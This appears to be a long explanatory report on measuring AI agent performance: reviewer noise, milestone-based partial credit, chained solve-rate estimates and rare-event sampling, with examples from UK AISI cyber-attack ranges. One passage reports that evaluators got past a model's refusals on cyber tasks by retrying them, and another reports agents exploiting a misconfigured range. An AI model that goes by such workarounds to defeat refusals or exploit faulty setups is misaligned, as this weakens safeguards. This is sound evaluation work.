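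For some work, nobody can write the grading criteria in advance. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished AI papers, so the agents could not look up the answers or remember them from training. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each had six days, $3,000 of model usage and additional computing power for experiments. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues then asked researchers who had written those papers to review the results.

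The authors rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in their computing environment, but the authors objected to their reasoning. One agent had tried a few ways of detecting when a model's data had changed, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such method could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". An automatic check could have detected that both papers exceeded the page limit, but it would have had trouble identifying this error in reasoning.

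### How far to trust the reviewers

Expert reviewers make errors too. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. A single acceptance or rejection at such a conference is therefore weak evidence of a paper's quality.

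The scores in the study by Kirgis and colleagues were low enough that this kind of noise probably did not decide the outcome. A rerun with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions also produced many of the same faults. Bias is harder to rule out because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, had their own preferred answers to the questions, and co-authored the study. They also did not review a human-written paper under the same conditions, so there is no equivalent of METR's 68 percent to show how strict they were.

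The study had a similar problem with the agents' built-in AI reviewer, which rejected every draft, in agreement with the human experts. Because both final papers were bad, Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or simply rejected everything. Testing for both false fails and false passes requires a mix of good and bad work.

More reviews average out random disagreement between reviewers, but not a standard that one reviewer applies consistently. In METR's March study, the adjusted gap between tests and maintainers was 18.3 points for scikit-learn and 43.1 for pytest. Only one maintainer reviewed the pytest patches, so the data cannot show whether the project or that person has higher standards. Several reviewers per item would help separate the two but would require more expert time. Writing the 150 tasks in the first FrontierCode already took at least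 6,000 hours of it, at 40 hours per task.

It takes less expert time to let the automatic grader score every trial and have experts review random samples of its passes and fails. Suppose an agent passes 60 percent of its trials, and experts accept half of the sampled passes and 4 percent of the sampled fails. The corrected solve rate is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 32 percent. METR's March study used a similar method, in which maintainers reviewed the passes and only a few of the fails.

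The method is less helpful when successes are rare. If an agent passes once in 400 trials, an expert can easily check that one pass. But to be 95 percent confident that the grader missed fewer successes than it found, the expert would have to inspect about 1,200 failures and find none that should have passed.

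## Partial credit and locating failures within one run

Few evaluators can have an expert inspect 1,200 failed trials, but software can record which milestones each one reached and give partial credit for them.

In the repair task, suppose a working program earns half the credit and the right figure earns the other half. The agent repairs the program 1 time in 20 and completes the whole task 1 time in 400, so its average score is about 2.6 percent, roughly ten times its solve rate. The chance that a hundred trials all score zero is 0.6 percent with partial credit, compared with 78 percent when only complete success counts.

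The evaluator cannot calculate the solve rate from an average of this kind. An agent that always repairs the program but never finds the figure averages 50 percent, with a solve rate of zero. An agent that completes half its trials and earns no credit in the rest also averages 50 percent, but its solve rate is 50 percent.

### Detecting a milestone

If the milestone is a change in the agent's environment, code can check for it directly. *MineExplorer* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this in the video game Minecraft. Its tasks have one to four stages, some of which are left out of the instructions. For example, an agent told to mine a block may have to work out that it needs a tool first. For each stage, code checks a fact about the game, such as whether the agent holds enough of some item or has entered a certain area. These checks have to run throughout the trial, because an agent can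 pick up an item and use it up before the end.

Other graders search the text that the agent's commands print. *SUPER* (2024), an early benchmark of this type, has 45 tasks in which an agent must get the code from a research paper running and report the results of an experiment. Experts solved each task, and the benchmark's developers picked two to six text patterns, called "landmarks", from the output of each solution. One landmark is the line "\*\*\* training completed \*\*\*". The agent's landmark score is the percentage of a task's landmarks that appear anywhere in the agent's output.

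A language model can also judge whether the agent reached a milestone. *DataClawBench* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 492 questions about companies, industries and government policies, and about 2 million records to search for the answers. Each milestone is an intermediate result with a known correct value. The judging model reads the log of the agent's work and gives credit if the value appears there, or if the agent correctly completed a later milestone that depends on it.

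### Milestones that miss good work or accept bad work

Milestone checks can produce false passes and false fails. In *SUPER*, a training script that runs with the wrong settings still prints that training is complete, so the agent gets credit for a stage it did wrong. An agent that takes a different valid route may never print the expected line, and so miss the credit. The developers thought this second error unlikely for their landmarks, but they scored the final answer separately so that an unusual route could not turn a correct answer into a failure. A correct answer with a low landmark score is a sign that the agent either found another route or guessed.

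DataClawBench's rule about later milestones reduces this problem. One of its questions asks for the ratio between a company's profit per employee and the median for its industry. A correct ratio is good evidence that the agent had the median, even if the agent never printed it. But the rule helps only when a later result is right, so an agent that takes an unplanned route and then makes a mistake near the end may still get no credit for sound work. Zhang, Ye and colleagues had a human expert and several AI agents solve each question independently. They accepted the expert's milestones whenever all the final answers matched, although matching answers do not show that everyone took the same route.

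For MineExplorer, AI agents generated 1,039 tasks and their milestone rules, and human annotators checked them by watching Claude Opus 4.6 attempt each task. The annotators accepted a task only if every rule correctly reflected its intended stage, the stages depended on one another coherently, and the scene scored at least 4 out of 5 for quality. Ju and colleagues kept the 813 tasks (78 percent) that passed. They also report that the milestone grader was reliable under human evaluation.

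The share of accepted tasks fell from 89 percent for one-stage tasks to 66 percent for four-stage tasks. If each stage had an independent 11 percent chance of a fault, about 63 percent of the four-stage tasks would have been sound, close to the actual figure. Long lists of milestones therefore need more careful checking than short ones.

### Adding milestones up

The simplest score gives every milestone equal weight. DataClawBench's progress rate is the share of a task's milestones that a model reached, calculated for tasks where its final answer was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 45.1 percent and Kimi-K2.5 averaged 19.2 percent. These averages cover different tasks, because each model failed different questions. Claude answered 63.4 percent of the questions correctly and Kimi 26.3 percent, so the questions Claude failed were probably harder on average, and the comparison may understate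 its lead.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues also measure how promptly the agent made progress. If the reference solution takes N steps, a milestone reached within N steps counts fully, and one reached later, at step t, counts γ^(t−N), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a milestone reached seven steps late would count 0.48. The final score is the average over the milestones the agent reached. Missed milestones do not lower it, so an agent that reaches one easy milestone within N steps and then gives up gets a perfect score. Kimi-K2.5 scores 0.57 on this measure and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 0.41, although Gemini reached many more milestones (33.6 percent).

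Partial credit can also rank agents differently from complete successes. On the MineExplorer tasks with two to four stages, GPT-5.4 reached more of the milestones than GPT-5.2 (43.4 percent against 40.9) but completed fewer tasks (7.6 percent against 9.8). These gaps are small and could be noise. The gap is much clearer in ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark that grades progress on a scale of 16 capabilities. TechInformed reports that the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 32 and 24 percent. Yet Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious outcome on any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models achieved it on 20 of them on average. The partial score is useful for tracking whether a model is improving, but the number of most serious outcomes matters more for deciding whether it is dangerous today.

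### A 32-step exercise

UK AISI gives partial credit in The Last Ones, an exercise that simulates a company's computer network. An agent has to complete 32 steps in sequence, and its score is the number of steps it completes. According to The Decoder, UK AISI also groups the steps under nine larger milestones.

UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. No model finished the exercise, so all seven would have scored zero if only complete successes counted.

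The first complete runs came in April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps, with a budget of 100 million tokens. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later finished 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

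In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the model as well behind the leading cyber-capable models. The news site Forkast reports that Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in this exercise and completed one run in ten, while leading American models averaged 28.5 steps.

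The last column of the table below is calculated from the other figures. Mythos Preview's ten runs covered about 220 steps in total. The three complete runs account for 96 of these, which leaves 124 for the other seven, or about 18 each.

| Model | Token budget | Average steps | Complete runs | Average steps in incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | none | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | none | 9.8 |
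| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | none | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (first version) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 | about 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 100 million | 17 | 1 of 10 | about 15 |

Mythos Preview's average of 22 therefore does not describe a typical run. It finished three runs, and the others stopped around step 18 on average, only slightly beyond Opus 4.6's average of 16. Much of its lead came from the three finished runs. Kimi K3 and Opus 4.6 have nearly the same average, but only Kimi K3 ever finished a run.

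Very different numbers of complete runs can produce the same average. The American models' average of 28.5 steps could come from runs that all stopped at step 28 or 29, or from a set in which three in four runs were complete and the rest stopped at around step 18. Evaluators who publish average steps should therefore also publish each run's score, or at least the number of complete runs.

The steps also differ greatly in how much work they take. In the study of seven models, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69 percent. UK AISI estimated that these steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole exercise, or 43 percent. That averages about 16 minutes for each completed step and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten. Going from step 5 to step 10 is a smaller achievement than going from step 25 to step 30, though both add five to the score.

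Weighting the steps by expert time would correct for this, but the weights would be only as good as the time estimates. In its Mythos Preview evaluation, UK AISI estimated the exercise at 20 hours instead of 14. The best early run covered 30 percent of the work if the six extra hours all belong to the last ten steps, and 60 percent if they all belong to the first 22. A simple count of steps stays the same when someone revises an estimate. Human time is also an imperfect guide to difficulty for a model, since some tasks that take people a long time are easy for models and some quick ones are hard.

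UK AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the tokens spent so far. One expensive run of 100 million tokens therefore also shows how far the agent would get on a budget of 10 million, provided that it does not pace itself to fit the budget. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised the average from 9.8 steps to about 16.

The institute's newer and harder exercise, Zero Energy, does not suit a list of steps because its designers planned no route through the network and could not know in advance which stages an agent would pass through. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports that both models in its title solved the exercise in every completed run and that GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Those results are clear without partial credit, but if every model had failed, the evaluators would have needed another way to define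 progress, such as which parts of the network an agent controlled.

### What the first missed milestone reveals

When each stage depends on the result of the one before, the first missed milestone matters most, because it can cause the later misses. Most DataClawBench questions have this structure. If the agent gets an industry total wrong, every figure calculated from it will be wrong too. An evaluator who counted those as separate failures might conclude that the agent is bad at arithmetic when it only looked up the wrong number.

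Where a run stops can change what a failure means. Cooling Tower, another UK AISI exercise, simulates an industrial control system, and the first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections, which come before the industrial systems, so UK AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems.

An agent can have serious weaknesses at stages other than the one where it most often fails. In the repair task, nearly all failures come at the first stage, the repair, but the agent is just as bad at the later calculation. Even if it always managed the repair, it would finish only 1 time in 20. The record contains little information about the calculation because only about 20 of 400 trials reach it. One success in 20 attempts is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent.

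Comparing the milestones an agent reached with the number of requests it made helps separate two kinds of failure. On the DataClawBench tasks they failed, GPT-5.4, Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-5 made about 12 to 19 requests to the model and reached about 18 to 20 percent of the milestones. Four other models made 32 to 42 requests and reached 22 to 34 percent. The first group may have given up too early, while the second kept searching with limited results. Telling an agent to continue might help in the first case but would probably help less in the second. Claude Opus 4.6 made relatively few requests on its failed tasks and still reached the largest share of milestones, so Zhang, Ye and colleagues conclude that longer exploration does not reliably lead to progress.

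A missed milestone does not show why the agent missed it. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says that the progress curves cannot show whether such a model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not keep a long plan going. DataClawBench has a similar limitation. Its experts wrote the milestones while working with cleaned data, so the list covers the main steps of the solution but not the search through messy files. An agent that misses the first milestone may have failed to find the right table, or found it and misread the units.

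### Finding the error in the transcript

Someone has to read the transcript to find the cause of a failure. *SUPER* analysed its agents' runs and found that the agents were better at well-defined problems, such as fixing an error message, than at exploring unfamiliar code to understand its structure. The landmarks alone would not have shown this, because trouble with either task can stop an agent before the same line of output.

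Reading through a run to find where it failed is slow, and the decisive error may come long before any visible sign of trouble. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs from five existing benchmarks and had computer science students mark the earliest step in each that introduced a decisive error the agent never repaired. Later steps that only carry the error forward do not count. If one agent gives another a faulty instruction and the second follows it, the students mark the step that gave the instruction.

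In one of these runs, a team of agents planned a trip. At step 73, an agent began recording nightly hotel prices as the price for two nights. The agents later checked the plan and corrected a mistake in the budget for food and activities, but the hotel total stayed wrong to the end. The run would have passed a milestone for producing a complete budget, and would have failed a check of the final cost many steps after the error. In the median run, 48 steps followed the decisive error, and in 28 percent of runs more than 100 did.

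Automatic methods rarely find the exact step where a run went wrong. Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested five existing methods with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, including giving it the whole transcript at once, going through the transcript step by step, and repeatedly halving the part suspected of containing the error. The best of the five found the exact step in 13.2 percent of runs, while the researchers' own method found it in 24.1 percent. Their method summarises the transcript in segments, uses the summaries to pick suspicious steps, and retrieves the original text of those steps. Where agents passed instructions to one another, it also retrieves the earlier instructions so that the model can judge whether an agent made the error or carried it over from those instructions.

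The new method picks a step within five of the correct one in 37.4 percent of runs, which would often be close enough for a person who is going to read that part of the transcript anyway. Stronger models helped only a little. On a smaller set of 200 runs, the method found the exact step 27 percent of the time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 30 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5 percent with Kimi K3. The five models tested did not include the strongest models of late 2026.

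People also find the task hard. When two students independently marked the same run, they chose the same step in only 40.3 percent of 310 comparisons, and in 38.1 percent their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements and dropped 60 of 1,200 runs because of ambiguity or other problems with the labels. Automatic methods may therefore score low partly because, in some runs, several steps could reasonably be called decisive. Still, a random guess in a run of median length would be right less than 1 percent of the time, so even 24 percent accuracy is useful for deciding where to start reading.

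Evaluators can also use software to help them read a transcript rather than to judge it. UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators follow an agent's work, choose which parts to examine closely and check their interpretation against the transcript. Checking the interpretation matters because both models and people often pick the wrong step.

### Telling a faulty task from a weak agent

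If every run stops at the same milestone, the agent may lack a skill, or the task may be broken at that point. Running a stored solution, as Harbor's Oracle does, is a good first test of which explanation is right. The evaluator can also confirm that the solution triggers each milestone's check in turn. An agent that does nothing should trigger none of them.

A stored solution can pass even when the instructions leave out something essential, because its author already knew what to do. *SUPER* dealt with this by asking its experts to report every decision that the task description had not settled, such as a setting with no default value, and adding those decisions to the instructions. It also ran each solution several times to confirm that the result stayed the same.

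Results from other agents also help locate a failure. If any agent has passed a stage by legitimate means, the stage is possible, so another agent's failure there is more likely to be its own. UK AISI reports that no model had completed Cooling Tower before the newer version of Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. Until then, evaluators could not rule out a fault in the later stages from the scores alone. If every current agent fails a stage, that is weaker evidence of a fault in it, since the stage may just be hard.

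The transcript usually gives the best evidence. If the agent took the right action and the environment returned an unrelated error, or the milestone check did not respond, the task is at fault. If the agent never tried the right action, the evaluator should ask whether the instructions gave it any reason to. The agent may also have refused, which scores alone don't distinguish from a lack of ability. UK AISI reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused some of the institute's shorter cybersecurity tasks, and that the institute got around this by repeating the attempt a few times.

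Faults can also make a task too easy, and these are harder to notice because evaluators investigate successes less closely than failures. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a network configuration mistake in the Zero Energy exercise gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. Where a task does have a planned sequence, milestones can expose such a shortcut. If an agent reaches a late stage without passing an earlier one, it has found a valid alternative, it has exploited a fault in the set-up, or the check for the earlier stage is broken. The evaluator has to read the transcript to find out which.

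## Estimating a solve rate from prepared starting points

An evaluator cannot convert partial credit into a solve rate, but can get one from the same milestones with the chained milestone estimate, which multiplies the success rates of separately tested stages. For a task with n milestones,

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where p is the solve rate and pᵢ is the chance of passing milestone i for an agent that has passed all the earlier ones.

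In the procedure Højmark and colleagues describe, the evaluator lists the milestones in the order the agent must pass them and gives each a correct answer that code can check. The prompt tells the agent to submit its result at each milestone. The evaluator starts 100 trials from the beginning and stops each one at its first submission. If the submission is right and the agent has messages left, the software saves the text of the run and the number of messages remaining. For the second milestone, the software runs 100 more trials, each time restoring a saved run picked at random and letting the agent continue to its next submission. It does the same for each later milestone, then multiplies the success rates to estimate the solve rate.

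The DeepMind team combined the stages with a Bayesian formula instead. According to Højmark and colleagues, the formula's central estimate matches the plain product when the prior has no weight.

### How much precision the method gains

Suppose the evaluator runs N independent trials at each milestone. The observed success rate at milestone i has mean pᵢ and variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N. The mean of its square is the variance plus pᵢ², which equals pᵢ²(1 + aᵢ/N), where aᵢ = (1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ is the odds against passing the milestone. If the agent passes a milestone 1 time in 20, aᵢ is 19.

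For independent quantities, the mean of a product is the product of the means. The chained estimate therefore has mean p, which makes it unbiased under these assumptions, and subtracting p² from the mean of its square gives its exact variance:

p² [(1 + a₁/N)(1 + a₂/N) … (1 + aₙ/N) − 1].

The variance of the chained estimate is never larger than that of an estimate from N end-to-end trials. To see why, let f(t) = (1 + a₁t)(1 + a₂t) … (1 + aₙt), where aᵢ = 1/pᵢ − 1. The chained variance is p²[f(1/N) − 1]. Since f(1) = 1/p, the end-to-end variance, p(1 − p)/N, equals p²[f(1) − 1]/N. The polynomial f has no negative coefficients, so it is convex for positive t, and between t = 0 and t = 1 its curve never rises above the straight line joining its endpoints. At t = 1/N, that line has height 1 + [f(1) − 1]/N. So f(1/N) − 1 is at most [f(1) − 1]/N, and multiplying both sides by p² gives the result.

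Højmark and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their appendix with a simpler formula, p²(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)/N. This approximation drops the cross terms from multiplying out the brackets. With 100 trials per stage of the repair task, it understates the variance by about 9 percent. The error is much larger for small samples. With ten trials at each of four stages that the agent passes 1 time in 10, the exact variance is more than three times the approximate one.

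For the repair task with N = 100, the chained estimate has a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points, compared with 0.50 for 100 end-to-end trials. Its variance is about 9.6 times smaller, so matching it would take about 960 end-to-end trials. The chained estimate has about a 1 percent chance of being zero, compared with 78 percent for the estimate from 100 end-to-end trials.

That comparison slightly favours the chained estimate, which uses 200 single-stage attempts. If every full trial stopped when the repair failed, 100 trials would contain only about 105 stage attempts. With the same number of stage attempts for both methods, the chained estimate's variance would be about five times smaller, instead of 9.6 times. In practice, an agent may not notice that its repair failed and may continue to the end, which adds stage attempts to the full trials and brings the advantage closer to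 9.6.

Each added milestone helps less than the one before. The table shows a task with the same 1 in 400 solve rate, split into equally difficult stages, with 100 independent trials assumed per stage.

| Stages | Success rate per stage | Standard deviation as a share of the solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end-to-end) | 0.25% | 200% |
| 2 | 5% | 65% |
| 4 | 22% | 38% |
| 8 | 47% | 30% |
| 16 | 69% | 27% |

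The gain also depends on how evenly the milestones divide the difficulty. If the agent managed the repair half the time and the calculation 1 time in 200, the variance would only halve. A milestone that the agent always passes brings no gain. The method is hardly worth the effort for tasks that agents often complete. At a solve rate of 30 percent, for example, two equally hard stages reduce the variance by less than a third.

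### Human solutions or the agent's own runs

The evaluator can prepare the starting state for a later milestone from a human-written golden solution, as the DeepMind team did, or from the agent's own successful runs. A golden solution works even if the agent has never passed the earlier stages. However, every attempt then starts from a single state that the agent might never produce, rather than from the variety of states it would reach.

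Taking starting points from the agent's own runs avoids this problem, because states appear in the saved runs about as often as the agent reaches them. If the evaluator picks at random from these runs, the chained estimate, averaged over many repeats of the whole evaluation, equals the agent's true rate of success by the planned route.

A single evaluation can still be far off when it has few saved runs. In the repair task, 100 attempts at the first stage yield about five working programs, and each of the 100 attempts at the second stage starts from one of those five. Suppose half of the agent's repairs leave tidy code, from which it finishes the calculation 1 time in 10, and the other half leave code from which it never finishes. The average is still 1 in 20, but the variance of the second stage's measured rate is about twice what the formula gives, and running more trials from the same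 five programs does not remove the extra variance. There is also a 3 percent chance that the agent can't finish from any of the five programs, and then the estimate is zero no matter how many trials are run.

The proof above assumes independent trials, so it does not cover attempts that share a starting state. In the extreme case, the quality of the repair completely determines whether the calculation succeeds. Further attempts from the same five programs then only repeat their five outcomes, and the chained estimate is slightly noisier than a count of full runs.

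### A test against measured solve rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, each with two to eight milestones. The tasks involved running code, using a terminal and solving logic and maths problems. They used OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024, with GPT-3.5 Turbo for the easier tasks and GPT-4o for most of the others. They ran 100 trials at each milestone and compared the chained estimate with the success rate in 100 full trials.

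The same full trials were graded under both rules. When a trial counted as a success only if the agent submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the method's 97.5 percent confidence interval contained the measured rate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the interval fell entirely below the measured rate for seven of the ten.

| Task | Chained estimate | Full trials, planned route | Full trials, final answer only |
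|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt (solve puzzles to find the next file) | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume (calculate quantities of a gas) | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Fibonacci square (calculate a number and use it twice) | 24.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Average of all ten tasks | 44.4% | 46.1% | 58.2% |

The two columns for full trials show that most of the error came from successes that didn't follow the planned sequence. In the scavenger hunt, the agent found the right final answer in 79 trials but followed the planned sequence in only 46 of them. The other 33 account for most of the 40-point gap between the chained estimate and the outcome-based rate. On average over the ten tasks, the estimate was less than 2 points below the rate for the planned route and almost 14 points below the rate for the final answer. The multiplication therefore gave a good estimate of the probability of succeeding by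 the planned route, but evaluators usually want the probability of succeeding by any route.

Two of the seven misses were narrow. In one, the upper limit of the interval was 75.3 percent and the measured rate was 76 percent. At that level, a rate measured in 100 trials has a standard deviation of about 4 points, so these two misses could be noise. The gaps for the scavenger hunt and the freon task are far too large to be noise.

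The method is mainly meant for estimating rare successes, but the experiment provides little evidence of its accuracy for them. Nine of the ten tasks had solve rates of 20 percent or more, so an ordinary count of successes would have been good enough. Højmark and colleagues also chose highly sequential tasks, which suit the method, and they expect the bias to be worse for complex real-world work.

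### Why the estimate misses successes

Some tasks can be completed in several orders. For example, a programmer can often fix the bugs in a large codebase in any order. If the evaluator prescribes one order, runs that follow a different order do not count towards the estimate, even if they succeed.

An agent can also skip a stage by guessing. In one of the ten tasks, a milestone had 12 possible answers, so an agent that had failed the earlier milestones still had a 1 in 12 chance of guessing correctly. An agent can also take a route that the task's designers did not foresee. One maths problem called for a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour, so its intermediate values differed from the stored ones even though its method was valid.

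In other cases, the agent makes the expected progress but the grader does not detect it, for example because the agent forgot to submit an intermediate result or submitted it in the wrong format. Models also sometimes guessed the output of a long program correctly without running it.

More trials cannot correct any of these errors. Suppose the agent in the repair task can also read the broken program and work out its output by hand, which raises its solve rate from 0.25 to 1.25 percent. The chained estimate still averages 0.25 percent. With 100 trials, its typical error is about 1 percentage point, roughly the same as for end-to-end scoring. With 400 trials, end-to-end scoring's typical error falls to about 0.6 points, but the chained estimate's stays at about 1.

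The method suits tasks whose steps have only one sensible order. To set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address, probably in that order. A task such as building a website has no such sequence, so a list of milestones for it would exclude most good solutions.

### When the starting state changes the answer

In the hardest of the ten tasks, which involved modifying a small program twice, the agent passed the first milestone in seven of 100 trials, and all seven solutions looked poor. Continuing from those solutions gave a chained solve-rate estimate of 0.1 percent. When the evaluators reran the second milestone from a human-written golden solution, the estimate rose to 4.3 percent. The solve rate in full trials that followed the planned route was 1 percent.

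The first milestone's success rate was the same in both calculations, so the second stage's rate must have risen from about 1 percent to more than half. That difference is too large to be chance. It is less clear which estimate was better, because the 1 percent comes from a single success in 100 trials, and the exact 95 percent interval for that rate (0.03 to 5.4 percent) includes both estimates. In any case, a chained estimate that uses a golden solution can be too high as well as too low, so an evaluator cannot treat it as a lower bound on what an agent can do.

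A golden solution can raise the estimate partly because it contains no mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns, looking up a number for each word they were given and adding it. They edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even those with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect when the history was correct.

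A model of this kind would do better from a clean golden solution than from its own untidy work. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so the bias may be smaller for agents built on reasoning models. This evidence is limited because the task was very simple and the models did not see their reasoning from earlier turns. Golden solutions can also lower the estimate, for instance if the agent has to spend time understanding code it did not write.

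The agent's remaining budget is also part of the starting state. If an agent with 30 messages usually spends 20 on the repair, giving it a repaired program and all 30 messages makes the second stage too easy. *Reach or Solve?* (Liu and Qian, 2026) therefore treats a state as the environment, the visible history and the remaining budget together.

Liu and Qian compared two versions of the same model in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. One had learned by imitating demonstrations, and the other had further training by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards. One of the versions acted until it was exactly two actions from success, and then each version tried to finish from an identical copy of that state. The overall success rate is the share of runs that reach such a state multiplied by the share of those that finish, as in a chained estimate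 with two milestones. By the end of the budget, the version trained by reinforcement learning had reached these states about six times as often as the other. Comparing how well each version finished from the states it had reached itself would have left out this difference. It would also have tested the versions on different states, perhaps giving one of them only the easy tasks.

Liu and Qian also tested whether states from elsewhere can substitute for the ones a model reaches. Reinforcement learning raised the finishing rate more when the trained version had also begun the task. Finishing rates in a separate set of states, which neither version had reached in the runs under study, predicted most of this effect. This suggests that such states can work if they match the real ones in the type of task and the distance left to success. Software can calculate that distance exactly in ALFWorld,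 but nobody can in most agent tasks.

Estimating a solve rate from prepared states assumes that they can represent the states an agent reaches in use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call this the "transport assumption" and point out that testing the milestones does not test it. The assumption can fail when several stages depend on the same cause. Suppose the agent passes both stages of the repair task when its test environment includes a certain software package and fails both when it doesn't. If 1 environment in 20 includes the package, the agent's solve rate is 1 in 20. An evaluator who tests each stage in a fresh environment will find a rate of 1 in 20 for each, multiply the two and report 1 in 400. Starting the second stage from full copies of the successful first-stage runs avoids this error, because those copies include the package.

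The same error can arise when an evaluator averages over tasks before multiplying. If an agent passes each of two stages 90 percent of the time in one task and 10 percent in another, the average rate is 50 percent per stage, and the product is 25 percent. The evaluator has to multiply within each task before averaging, which gives 81 percent and 1 percent for the two tasks and a true average solve rate of 41 percent.

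### The same idea in rare-event sampling

Engineers face the same problem when they estimate failure rates for structures and networks that almost never fail. One solution, multilevel splitting, dates back to at least 1951. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) describes its simplest form. The designer sets a series of levels between normal operation and failure. Whenever a simulated run reaches the next level, the software saves a checkpoint. It then starts new runs from randomly chosen checkpoints until it has as many runs as before. Multiplying together the shares of runs that pass each level gives an estimate of the probability of failure. The chained milestone estimate works the same way when its starting points come from the agent's own runs.

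Højmark and colleagues compare the milestone method with subset simulation, a close relative. Subset simulation makes small random changes to cases that have passed a level and keeps the changed versions that still pass, instead of restarting from saved checkpoints. It also doesn't need stages set in advance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) explains that methods of this family can score each case and choose the next threshold from the scores observed so far, for example so that a tenth of the cases pass.

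Subset simulation can require far fewer samples than ordinary sampling. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000. Estimating that probability to within 10 percent takes about 10 million ordinary samples, or about 100,000 with subset simulation (20,000 for each of five levels). The variance formula above gives the subset simulation estimate a relative standard deviation of about 5 percent if all the samples are independent. The real error is larger because each sample is a modified version of an earlier one, so the samples are not fully independent.

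In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used subset simulation to estimate how often a randomly generated prompt makes a commercial model produce an extremely long response. They could reach the models only by sending prompts. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, they began with 1,000 prompts, and the longest tenth of the responses exceeded 878 tokens. They varied the prompts behind those responses and kept the variants whose responses were still that long. The longest tenth now exceeded 1,719 tokens, and repeating the process raised the threshold to 8,118. In the final group, about a third of the responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability was 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

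This took 3,700 calls to the model. Ordinary sampling would have found about one such response in that many calls. In four cases where Eshra and colleagues also ran ordinary sampling, the average of five estimates agreed with its result. They make no claim about accuracy for events rarer than these. The figures apply only to their artificial prompts, which they built from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. Changing the smaller model sometimes changed the estimate by a factor of up to 100.

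Response length is a convenient score because software can measure it for any response and the thresholds can rise gradually. Long agent tasks rarely have such a score. Wang and colleagues consider the design of intermediate events the bottleneck of subset simulation, and they replace the hand-made score with one learned from labelled examples of failures and normal cases. The score that worked best for recognising handwritten digits did worse on attempts to make a language model break its rules, so they had to use another. Learned scores also need examples of the rare event, and an evaluator has none if no agent has completed the task.

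Parulekar and Liu's own method has a weakness similar to that of golden solutions. They look for internal states that lead a small model to produce a given rare word by sampling from a distribution fitted to the model's real states, so their estimate is only as good as that fit.

In importance sampling, the evaluator instead samples from an altered model in which the event is more common, then weights each result to correct for the alteration. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses deliberately unsafe versions of a model to estimate harmful-response probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, the altered model may almost never produce some kinds of event that the original model does produce. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that the few such cases that appear then get enormous weights, which makes the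 estimate unstable.

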